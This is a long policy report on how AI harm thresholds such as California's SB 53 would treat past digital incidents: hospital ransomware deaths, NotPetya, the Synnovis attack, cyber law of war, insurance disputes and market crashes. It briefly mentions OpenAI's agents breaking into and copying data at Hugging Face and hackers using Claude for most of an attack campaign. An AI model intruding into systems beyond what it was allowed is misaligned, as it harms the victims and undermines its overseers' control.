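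In June 2025, a year after the attack, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. Claims Journal (2025) described this as the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack contributed to a death.

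### From a locked file to a death

A software failure injures patients mainly through delay, diversion and missing information. The King's patient is an example of delay.

A cyberattack that forces a hospital to send patients elsewhere can harm people who never go near that hospital. After ransomware hit a San Diego hospital system in 2021, neighbouring emergency rooms received more ambulances and had longer waits. The number of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose by 127%, according to Good Morning America. In 2020, a woman died after a Düsseldorf hospital that couldn't admit emergencies because of ransomware sent her to another city. German prosecutors considered a homicide case but concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

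Harm from missing information is harder to see from outside a hospital. University of Minnesota health economist Hannah Neprash told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that staff who lose access to a patient's record may not know which drugs the patient is allergic to. In Alabama, a mother alleged in a lawsuit that a 2019 ransomware attack had kept doctors from seeing readings that showed her baby was in distress during birth. The baby died nine months later, as EconoFact's *The Cybersecurity Threat Ailing Healthcare* (2024) recounts, and the hospital settled the suit.

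Individual cases like these can't show how common such deaths are. In the 2023 working paper *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay tried to find out by comparing large groups of patients. They identified 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to the bills hospitals send to Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

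McGlave and colleagues compared the death rate of patients who were in a hospital when a cyberattack on it began with that of patients who had left the same hospital in the previous five weeks. That gap alone would be misleading, because people still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home. To estimate the attack's effect, they therefore subtracted the same gap measured at unattacked hospitals in the same state but a different local market. They also repeated the analysis with a second comparison group, hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

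The method works if hospitals can't anticipate an attack and change which patients they admit in advance. McGlave and colleagues found that nothing they could observe about a hospital consistently predicted when it would be attacked.

In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17 to 25%, and ambulance arrivals by 26%. Revenue from outpatient scans and other imaging, which depends heavily on computers, fell by 44%. The estimates for deaths changed between the working paper and the version that a journal published as Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces*:

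| Comparison group | Extra deaths per 100 patients, 2023 | Extra deaths per 100 patients, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the same state that nobody attacked | 0.77 | 1.27 |
| Hospitals that suffered an attack later | 1.2 | 1.40 |

Normally, about 3.7 in every 100 of these patients die in hospital, so the published estimates mean a rise to about 5. The first estimate was statistically weak in 2023, but the evidence was stronger in the published version, after the team matched attacked hospitals with more similar ones. The first comparison still has a wide margin of error, from about 0.4 to 2.1 extra deaths per 100 patients. Without the two largest attacks, its estimate falls slightly and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

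A bigger doubt is that, in the same working paper, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the extra hospital deaths may therefore be of people who would otherwise have died at home a few days later. That would make the attacks less deadly than the headline figure suggests, though the 30-day figures may also be too noisy to show an effect.

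ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly* quotes the researchers' estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. Those numbers fit the 2023 estimates if about 5,500 patients were in hospital when the attacks began. The published estimates would imply 70 to 77 deaths among those patients, with a margin of error on the lower figure from about 20 to nearly 120. Deaths among younger patients and those with other insurance would add to the total.

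### Why the official toll is so low

If the published estimate is right, a cyberattack causes roughly one extra death for every 75 patients already in hospital. Three of those 75 would have died anyway, and nobody can tell which of the four deaths was the extra one, since each has a medical cause to put on the death certificate. The extra deaths show up only when groups of patients are compared, so an incident report that lists the dead by name will leave them out.

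Jeff Tully, a doctor who worked on the San Diego study, told Michigan Public (2023) that there is little detailed data on individual patients partly because attacks also take down the systems that track their care. One in five ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers between 2016 and 2021 was missing from the federal government's database, according to SC Magazine's *Healthcare disruptions rise due to ransomware attacks though reporting gaps limit insights*.

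Health services can struggle to count the patients harmed by a cyberattack, even when they look for them. NHS data obtained by Bloomberg showed two cases of major harm and 11 of moderate harm from the Synnovis attack, as Claims Journal reported in January 2025. The Health Service Journal counted one severe case and 14 moderate ones, according to The Independent's *170 patients harmed as a result of cyber attack*. Saif Abed, a former NHS doctor who advises on cybersecurity, attributes this difficulty to the lack of a standard method. In Digital Health News' *Cyber security expert calls for public inquiry into Synnovis attack* (2025), he calls the single confirmed death a "total underestimate". He offers no alternative figure, but the American results make other deaths plausible.

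### The events against the thresholds

If an AI system had caused these events, whether each one met SB 53's $1 billion threshold would depend on whether business interruption counts as a loss of property. The Act does not make this clear.

| Event | Estimated loss | Over $1 billion with business interruption? | Over $1 billion without it? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | About $10 billion | Yes | Probably, because the worm destroyed so much data | None officially linked |
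| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion, for the Fortune 500 only | Yes | Doubtful, because machines and files survived | None officially linked |
| Change Healthcare | $3.09 billion, for UnitedHealth only | Yes | Only if the cost of the response counts | None officially linked |
| Synnovis | £32.7 million, for Synnovis only | No | No | One officially linked |
| Attacks on 163 American hospitals | Roughly $245 million in lost revenue | No | No | 42 to 67 estimated |

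The loss in the last row is a rough estimate. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an attack costs an average American hospital about $1.5 million in revenue, and multiplying that by 163 gives the total. The total excludes repairs and legal fees, which would raise it, but much of the lost revenue went to neighbouring hospitals, which took in most of the displaced patients.

None of these losses comes close to OpenAI's threshold. NotPetya would have had to cost 20 times as much to reach even $200 billion. The Council of Economic Advisers' upper estimate for all attacks on the American economy in 2016 is about half that. Lloyd's of London and the risk modelling firm Cyence estimated in 2017 that a major global attack could cost as much as $121 billion, which would also fall short. OpenAI could still use its capability threshold for hacking to restrict a model able to build something like NotPetya.

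The death counts depend more on the counting method than the financial losses do. Officially, one person died across all these events. If statistical deaths are included, the American hospital attacks alone may have killed more than 50 people, which is SB 53's threshold for deaths and serious injuries. But the Act counts each incident separately, and 42 to 77 deaths across 74 attacks is about one death per attack. The largest attack hit 22 hospitals and would account for around ten deaths at the same rate. Hospital ransomware therefore falls below the threshold, even though all of the harm in question is physical.

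The CrowdStrike outage would fall outside SB 53 for another reason. If an AI model had written the faulty update and an engineer had approved and released it, the model would have done none of the things SB 53 lists, so the loss wouldn't count even at $50 billion. The EU's rule on critical infrastructure probably wouldn't apply either, because it requires irreversible disruption and most of the machines were running again within a week.

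European law would be better suited to a case like the Synnovis cyberattack, because a single death, even one caused indirectly, is enough to require a report. But the ten-day reporting period would start only once the developer had grounds to suspect that its model was involved, and the hospital trust took a year to confirm publicly that the attack was linked to a death.

Nobody appears to have measured a comparable loss from a cyberattack that AI largely carried out. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations. A few of the break-ins succeeded, but Anthropic did not say how much they cost the victims. Anyone estimating what such attacks could cost still has to start from events like NotPetya, and the best-known total for NotPetya's losses has no published breakdown.

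## How the law of war and insurance treat loss without physical damage

Governments and insurers had to classify losses like NotPetya's before anyone wrote a threshold for AI. Governments needed to know whether a state uses force when it shuts down another country's banks by computer, and insurers whether a policy against fire and flood also covers a wiped hard drive. Both at first required physical damage, and both have since loosened that requirement in some cases.

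### Use of force and attack

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another but lets a state defend itself against an "armed attack". Most governments take that term to mean only the gravest uses of force, so a state can suffer illegal force without gaining the right to respond with force.

"Attack" on its own has a different meaning in the law of armed conflict, which applies once a war is under way. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines it as an act of violence against the adversary. Anyone planning such an attack must take precautions to spare civilians, and must call it off if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

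The usual guide to applying these rules to computers is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017), which a group of lawyers wrote under the direction of Michael Schmitt. It isn't law. It represents only its authors' views, according to *Tallinn Manual*, a web page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre behind the project.

Under the Manual's Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its "scale and effects" match those of a conventional operation that counts as one. The phrase comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The rule gives no formula, so the Manual lists eight factors that governments are likely to weigh. Severity matters most, and physical harm is enough by itself if it is more than trivial. The other factors include how soon the effects appear, how directly they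 follow from the operation, how easily they can be measured, and whether a military was involved.

Two of these factors, speed and measurability, are also among OpenAI's five tests. The Manual considers speed because harm that appears at once leaves governments less time to settle a dispute peacefully, a reason similar to the Frontier Model Forum's. But a risk must pass all five of OpenAI's tests, while governments weigh the Manual's factors together, so a slow operation can still be a use of force if it is severe enough.

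The Manual counts a wartime operation as an "attack" only if someone could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The test is based on expected harm because a commander has to apply it before giving the order.

Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, is the clearest case of a digital attack causing physical damage. It infected the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz and changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Analysts estimate that it ruined about 1,000 centrifuges. Saboteurs with explosives could have done similar damage. The Tallinn Manual reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force, though only some thought it grave enough to be an armed attack. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it.

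### A disabled financial system

Suppose that one government's malware stops another country's banks from making payments for two weeks. Engineers reinstall the software and restore the records from backups. No equipment breaks and nobody is hurt, but businesses lose tens of billions of dollars.

Governments disagree about this kind of case. The table applies the official positions collected in CCDCOE's *Use of force* and CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*.

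| State | Would it be a use of force? | Would it be an attack, if the two countries were at war? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Possibly: sabotage of a banking system is one of its examples | Depends on the consequences |
| Netherlands | Possibly, if the financial impact is very serious | No view given |
| France | Possibly, even without physical effects | Yes, because the victim had to reinstall its systems |
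| Italy | Arguable: Italy calls the question controversial | Yes, if banking counts as critical infrastructure |
| Israel | Not on its present view, though it may look at the question again | No, unless physical damage was expected to follow |
| United States | Doubtful: its tests centre on death, injury and destruction | Unclear: it considers both physical and other effects |

Norway goes furthest on economic harm. Its 2021 position covers digital sabotage of a financial system and other operations that cause "widespread economic effects and destabilisation". Finland was more cautious in 2020. It left open whether the collapse of a financial system could equal an armed attack, and warned that any answer should respect the Charter's purpose of preventing escalation. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, some of the experts who wrote the Manual thought that severe but non-destructive effects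 on critical infrastructure could amount to an armed attack.

Historically, economic harm did not count as a use of force. In 1945, the UN Charter's drafters considered and rejected extending the ban on force beyond armed force. Advisers to the Dutch government noted that suspending trade or freezing another state's assets can be very damaging, but neither has counted as force. If a large enough economic loss were sufficient to count, ordinary sanctions could become illegal force. The Norwegian and Dutch positions avoid this result by limiting the exception to cyber operations.

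No court has had to settle the matter. In 2021 Brazil said that, as far as was generally known, no state had claimed that a cyberattack violated the ban on the use of force. If that is right, even Iran had not made that claim about Stuxnet.

### Loss of function in wartime

States have given more definite answers on what counts as an "attack". *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found that 24 states had mentioned the term in their published positions. Twelve accepted that an operation could be an attack without physical damage, six took a narrower view, and six had not decided or didn't elaborate. Only 37 states had published any position on international law in cyberspace by October 2026, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava,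 2026).

France counts an operation as an attack if the target stops providing its service and someone has to repair or reinstall something to restore it. Costa Rica includes ransomware even when the encryption is temporary. Israel requires physical damage, but the damage can be indirect. Cutting the power to a military airfield may be an attack if a plane is likely to crash as a result.

The Manual's first edition, in a passage quoted in *The Law of Attack in Cyberspace*, records that most of its drafters accepted loss of function as damage if repair required new physical components, but disagreed about cases where reinstalling the operating system would be enough. On the stricter view, an encrypted computer is damaged if its hard drive needs replacing but not if a technician can wipe and reuse the drive, even though the victim may lose the same files and the same week of work in both cases.

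Some states' positions are hard to classify. New Zealand, for example, counts "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states that accept loss of function, but Biggio and Kastelic put it in the narrower group because they think the wording refers only to permanent loss.

States also disagree about whether data is an "object" that the law of war protects. Of the eleven that have addressed this, seven think it is, two think it isn't and two want further study. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argues that excluding essential civilian data such as medical files, tax records and bank accounts would create a serious gap in protection.

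### The effect of a narrow definition

Requiring physical damage for an armed attack restrains governments, because fewer events then entitle them to respond with force. The same requirement for an attack in wartime gives them more freedom, because an operation that doesn't count as an attack escapes the rules on excessive civilian harm and most of the rules on precautions. Ireland objects to the wartime requirement because essential protections for civilians might then not apply to operations that disable a civilian banking or electricity network.

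A government can set the threshold for an attack in wartime separately from the threshold for a use of force, as Italy does. Italy counts disruption of critical infrastructure as an attack in wartime, but calls loss of function a controversial basis for finding a use of force. This combination is sensible if classing an operation as an attack means it must be carried out with care, while classing it as a use of force may bring a state closer to war. The United States uses a single threshold for force and armed attack, so a broader definition of force would also enlarge the right to fight back.

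AI thresholds are closer to the wartime rules on attack, since both require someone to take precautions. Compared with those rules, the injury requirement in California's SB 53 looks very narrow. Even Israel's definition of an attack includes physical damage to objects, and it applies as soon as harm is expected.

Even the broader wartime definitions leave gaps. Germany's and Costa Rica's exclude operations that only break into a network and copy data. They would leave out much of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and also the theft of a model's weights, because the original model keeps working. Governments have long spied on one another and don't treat every theft of secrets as violence, but that tolerance need not extend to the theft of a dangerous AI model.

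International law still lets a state respond to another state's illegal act when that act falls short of an armed attack. The injured state can take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal, to make the other state stop. Jensen (2017), in an article also called *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, explains that countermeasures must not amount to force, must be proportionate to the injury, and should be reversible as far as possible. The injured state usually has to give notice first. Jensen points out that these limits are stricter than the rules on self-defence, and that much hostile cyber activity falls short of an armed attack.

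### Property, liability and "silent cyber"

Ordinary property insurance covers physical loss or damage. An adjuster can inspect a burnt warehouse and price the repairs, and insurers can calculate premiums from long records of past fires. A fire in one city also doesn't cause fires in distant ones, so the premiums of many customers can pay for the losses of a few. Cover for lost business usually requires physical damage too, so a factory can claim for weeks it is idle after a fire, but not for weeks it is idle because it has no orders.

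Liability policies, which pay when the policyholder harms someone else, have similar limits. The standard American wording covers bodily injury and property damage, and defines property damage as physical injury to tangible property or the loss of its use. Since the early 2000s it has specified that electronic data is not tangible property.

Many older insurance policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded cyberattacks. Insurers call the resulting exposure "silent cyber". An insurer might have to pay for a malware attack under a policy it had priced for fires and storms, or a customer might learn only after an attack that it wasn't covered.

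Insurers responded by selling separate cyber policies, which typically cover lost data, interrupted business, investigations and claims by people whose data has leaked. In 2019 Lloyd's of London told the insurers in its market to say whether each policy covered cyber losses, starting with property policies in January 2020.

Customers who buy the right policy can therefore now claim for losses without physical damage. Insurers worry more about losses that hit many customers at once. From March 2023, Lloyd's required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. An attack can do this without physically damaging anything, so the two-week banking failure could be uninsured because of its scale.

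### Merck's claim for NotPetya

The drug company Merck had no separate cyber insurance when NotPetya infected more than 40,000 of its machines, according to SC Magazine's *Settlement reached on Merck claim on NotPetya attack*. It claimed on its property policies instead. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported a claim of $1.4 billion, well above the $870 million usually given as Merck's loss.

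Merck had bought 26 policies that together provided $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. Several insurers settled early. By the time the case reached an appeal court, the eight remaining insurers were disputing $699 million.

Merck could claim for lost data because its insurance policies defined physical loss to include the destruction or corruption of data and software. A separate clause, headed "non physical damage", covered interruptions when a malicious act stopped Merck's computer equipment from working.

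The insurers relied instead on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Their consultant had concluded that people working for Russia very probably carried out the attack. The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will or a desire to do harm.

A trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. He found that no court had applied a war exclusion to similar facts, and that the insurers had known about cyberattacks for years without changing their wording. The Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court agreed in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). The judges held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a supplier of accounting software was too far removed from that. They didn't decide whether Russia was responsible, and they declined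 to define which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

Earlier cases helped Merck because the harm in them came from fighting a war. Courts had applied similar exclusions to a milk plant near Saigon that burned after a military flare landed on it, and to veterans' claims over the herbicide Agent Orange. Scholars of international law also supported Merck, arguing that "war" and "hostilities" have long referred to armed force between states and that the American government had been careful not to broaden the terms.

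According to the law firm K&L Gates's *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023), the ruling was the first by an appeal court on how a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyberattack, and insurers were already proposing new exclusions. New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the case. Merck and the insurers settled in January 2024, just before the hearing, on terms that Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) described as confidential. The appeal ruling stands, but it interprets one contract and doesn't establish that every loss of data is physical damage.

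### Pure economic loss in tort

Tort law governs when someone who harms another person must pay compensation. In Britain and the United States, people usually can't get compensation for pure economic loss caused by someone else's carelessness.

The English case *Spartan Steel* (1973) shows how sharply the law can distinguish losses that follow from physical damage from those that don't. Contractors digging up a road cut the cable that powered a steelworks. The steelworks' owners recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit they would have made on it. They got nothing for the £1,767 of profit they lost on four further batches that they couldn't melt while the power was off. The same mistake caused that loss, but it didn't follow from damage to their property.

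Judges mostly justify the rule by pointing to the risk of unlimited liability. In a 1931 case about careless auditors, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Physical damage reaches a limited number of people, but the financial losses from a severed cable can spread to every business in a district and to their customers and suppliers.

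California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 2019, when it rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. New Jersey's Supreme Court has been more willing to allow such claims. In 1985 it let an airline sue a railway over a chemical leak that had forced the airline out of its terminal at Newark, because the railway could have foreseen harm to that particular business. The decision limits liability to those who were foreseeably at risk, but it does not require damage to their property.

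### Whether the reasons apply to AI thresholds

Calling a banking failure an armed attack risks escalation, which is a good reason for caution but hardly a reason to leave the same failure out of an AI threshold. A developer that adds safeguards or sends a report to a state office threatens nobody and gives no government a right to retaliate. Precautions can still slow development, as when OpenAI delayed parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra, so a threshold that stops a release should be higher than one that only requires a report.

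Predictability matters more here. Biggio and Kastelic describe it as one of the main objectives of international law, and a developer with 72 hours to file a report needs it too. But physical harm isn't always easy to identify, and the Synnovis death took a long time to confirm. France's test is roughly whether a system has stopped working and needs repair, which an engineer can often tell within hours. Unauthorised access to a model's weights can be just as clear once someone finds it.

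Insurers exclude some losses because they can't price them. The New Jersey judges, quoting an earlier case, said war exclusions exist for this reason, since nobody can calculate a fair premium for the dangers of a battlefield. A company that sets a harm threshold in dollars has a similar problem with forecasting, but a regulator asking for a report doesn't, because the event has already happened.

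Losses that insurers refuse to cover may need more precaution than other losses. If one attack disables thousands of companies at once, their insurance may not pay, and tort law may prevent most of them from recovering their losses from a careless developer. The developer would then bear little of the cost of its mistake, so it has less reason to prevent it.

The concern about unlimited liability is about compensation, which SB 53 doesn't require. The law caps the penalty for failing to report, however large the losses. Reports might still help victims sue, which could discourage developers from filing them. Keeping reports confidential, as California does, reduces that problem.

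## Sudden market crashes caused by automated trading and false news

On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value within half an hour, then regained much of it the same afternoon. The initial loss was a hundred times the usual estimate of NotPetya's cost. Depending on how losses are counted, the crash could be one of the costliest digital accidents on record or hardly a loss. Anyone setting an AI threshold in dollars has to decide how to count such losses, because AI systems can trade and can write the kind of false news that has moved markets before.

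### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In September 2010, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American stock markets and futures, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The joint report traced the crash to one large sale. Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt, and an investor that wanted to protect its shareholdings set a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The regulators called the seller only a "large fundamental investor", but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), press reports had widely named Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.

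The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon sold them on, often to one another. This raised the volume without adding any lasting buyers, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

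| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell what they had bought, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their own holdings, and the price drops another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
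| 2:45:33 | Trading restarts, buyers return and the price begins to climb |
| About 2:47 | The Dow Jones index reaches its low, nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Some individual shares had more extreme price swings than the indexes. Many trading firms had programmed their software to withdraw from the market after an abnormal price move, as the SEC's chairman explained that September (Schapiro (2010), in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*). After they withdrew, some orders could be filled only at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $40 to one cent, while shares in the auction house Sotheby's rose from $34 to $99,999.99, according to Haldane (2011), in *The race to zero*, a speech by a Bank of England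 director. The prices of 324 securities moved by more than 60%, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. But more than 98% of the shares traded were within 10% of their 2:40 price, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a review by a trade association for the securities industry.

People still disagree about the cause. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog, quotes CME Group, which runs the E-Mini market, objecting that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares every E-Mini transaction that day with those of the previous three days, and finds that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This suggests that they didn't panic, and that their usual practice of quickly reselling what they buy did not help against so large a sale. SIFMA lists illegal manipulation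 among the causes. In 2015, five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year.

The regulators therefore took almost five months to explain the crash, and they missed something that prosecutors later thought important. If an AI model had been one of the sellers, its developer could have reported the model's orders within days, but could hardly have known whether those orders caused the crash.

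### Three ways to count the loss

The $1 trillion is the peak fall in market value, calculated by multiplying the drop in each company's share price by its number of shares. Almost none of those shares were sold at the low price. A pension fund that made no trades between 2:30 and 3:00 had holdings worth about the same at the end as at the start.

A second figure is the money that passed from traders who sold too cheaply to those who bought from them. Many small investors sold through stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it drops below a chosen price. Schapiro put the value of such orders triggered between 2:30 and 3:00 at more than $2 billion. If each had sold for 10% less than the day's closing price, in her hypothetical example, the loss would have been more than $200 million.

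The regulators' figures also give a rough ceiling on the money transferred through mispriced trades. Just over $56 billion of shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00. If every trade had been 10% away from the right price, about $5.6 billion would have passed between buyers and sellers. A small share of trades were further off than that, but the exchanges cancelled the worst of them, and most trades were probably much closer to the right price. Futures would add to the total. Schapiro later called it a "very profitable day" for high-frequency traders, according to ICI's *SEC Chairman*, a fund industry account of her speech.

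The third figure is the lasting loss to the economy, meaning what the country could no longer produce or enjoy because of the crash. No official estimate exists. Firms spent staff time investigating the crash and rewriting software. If 1,000 firms had spent $50,000 each, the total would be $50 million, though these numbers are only a guess at the scale. Lost confidence might have cost much more. Investors withdrew money from share funds every week from the crash until Schapiro's speech four months later, though she allowed that they may have had other reasons. If mistrust had permanently lowered American share prices by 0.1%, companies would have been worth over $10 billion less and would have found it slightly harder to raise money.

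| What is counted | Size in the 2010 crash | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Peak fall in market value | About $1 trillion | Share prices at their lowest |
| Money passing between traders | From $200 million to about $6 billion, for shares | Schapiro's illustration, and the ceiling from trading volume |
| Lasting loss to the economy | Perhaps tens of millions, plus any lasting loss of confidence | A guess |

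The first figure is at least 150 times the second, and possibly 20,000 times the third.

In a harm threshold such as OpenAI's, "economic damage" should mean lasting loss. If damage were measured by the largest fall in share values, the 2010 crash would have exceeded the threshold for severe harm several times over, although most shareholders lost nothing. Counting that fall as a trillion-dollar harm would also mean counting the recovery a few minutes later as a benefit of nearly the same size.

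An incident trigger would be better based on the losses of identifiable people who traded at false prices, because nobody knows the lasting loss until long afterwards. Exchanges record every trade, so an investigator could estimate these people's losses fairly soon. Other traders gained what they lost, but that doesn't cancel the loss, just as a thief's gain doesn't cancel the victim's. The peak fall is still useful as an alarm, since an unexplained trillion-dollar movement needs investigating even if it reverses.

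### Knight Capital, a false tweet and a typing error

Later shocks were smaller, and their causes were easier to find. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, then the largest trader in American shares, began installing new software but missed one of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began running old code. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market and completed more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*.

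Knight Capital lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Outside investors rescued the firm with $400 million, and a competitor took it over the following year.

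The peak fall in market value hardly matters in Knight's case. Most of the $460 million Knight lost went to other traders, so the accident was comparable to the flash crash as a transfer of money. The lasting damage fell mainly on Knight and its shareholders.

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one sentence saying that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Because readers trusted the account, the S&P 500 fell by about 1%, which took some $136 billion off the value of its companies. The index recovered within minutes, after the news agency and the White House denied the story. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members in 2016.

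The Citigroup error of 2 May 2022 is the best documented of these cases. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. At roughly $7,650 a unit, that made an order for $444 billion. The bank's system produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down, and the trader overrode all the warnings that the system allowed anyone to override. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, sets out how far the order got:

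| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| The trader enters the order | $444 billion |
| Blocks that no trader can override stop part of it | $196 billion remains |
| A second system rejects seven more orders | $189 billion remains |
| Further controls suspend 242 orders during trading | $163 billion suspended |
| Exchanges complete sales before the trader cancels the rest | $1.4 billion sold |

The trader entered the order at 8:56 and cancelled it at 9:10. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA found that the desk had no absolute limit on the size of a whole basket of shares, although the bank's New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*,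 2024).

Citigroup's controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the mistaken order, and the trader cancelled most of the rest. But the $1.4 billion of completed sales still coincided with a sharp fall in share prices across Europe. A public holiday in Britain probably left fewer buyers than usual.

### What California's equity exemption leaves out

SB 53 doesn't treat a fall in the value of equity as a loss of property, so the $1 trillion fall in 2010 wouldn't count. The exemption may also cover the losses of people who sold at the bottom, since getting too little for a share is arguably a fall in equity value. It wouldn't cover losses on bonds or currencies. *Keeping up with fast markets* (Salmon, 2017), a speech by the Bank of England's head of markets, describes similar episodes in American government bonds in 2014 and in sterling in October 2016, when the pound briefly fell nearly 10%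 against the dollar. Even for these assets, a court might doubt that a lower price is a loss of property.

For trading accidents, the exemption usually makes no difference, because SB 53 counts harm only if a model does one of a few listed things, and selling too many shares by mistake isn't one of them. The exemption would matter if an AI agent, without meaningful human oversight, broke into a news agency's account and posted the same false tweet. That would be a cyberattack of the listed kind, and the $136 billion fall would be well over the law's $1 billion threshold, so only the exemption would keep the harm from counting.

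The best defence of the exemption is that share prices often fall for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. On 27 January 2025 the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed it could build a strong AI model cheaply and investors began to expect the world to buy fewer chips. A law that counted such a fall as damage would treat the effects of competition as a catastrophe.

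Counting falls in share prices would also count some losses twice. If a cyberattack costs a company $1 billion in repairs and stolen money, the total value of its shares will tend to fall by about that amount, because the company has that much less. These are good reasons to ignore price changes, but weaker reasons to ignore the money people lose when a hack or malfunction makes them sell at a false price. California could have exempted only price changes and still counted losses from completed sales.

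### What AI could change

The programs behind the crashes of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules. Newer systems can read news, learn from results and choose their own strategies, which could make a crash more likely.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that many firms may end up using similar models. If a few suppliers provide the models and data that most traders use, those traders may interpret an event the same way and all try to sell at once. The Board also warned about dependence on those suppliers and about cyberattacks.

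Experiments so far give this worry only partial support. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested language models on a classic exercise about herding. Each participant gets a private, imperfect clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and decides whether to trade. People often ignore their own clue and follow the crowd, or trade against the crowd for no good reason. The models relied more on their own clue and chose more rationally than people had, but Hansen and Lee could still lead them to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit.

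That is reassuring about copying, but the exercise gives every participant a separate clue. In a real market, thousands of instances of one model might read the same headline, and they would then act alike without copying anyone.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which language models placed orders. The models were instructed to act as, for example, value investors or market makers, and they followed these instructions even when they lost money by it. The market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira concluded that models with similar instructions could respond similarly and destabilise a market. The wording of a prompt could therefore matter as much as the choice of model in a real firm.

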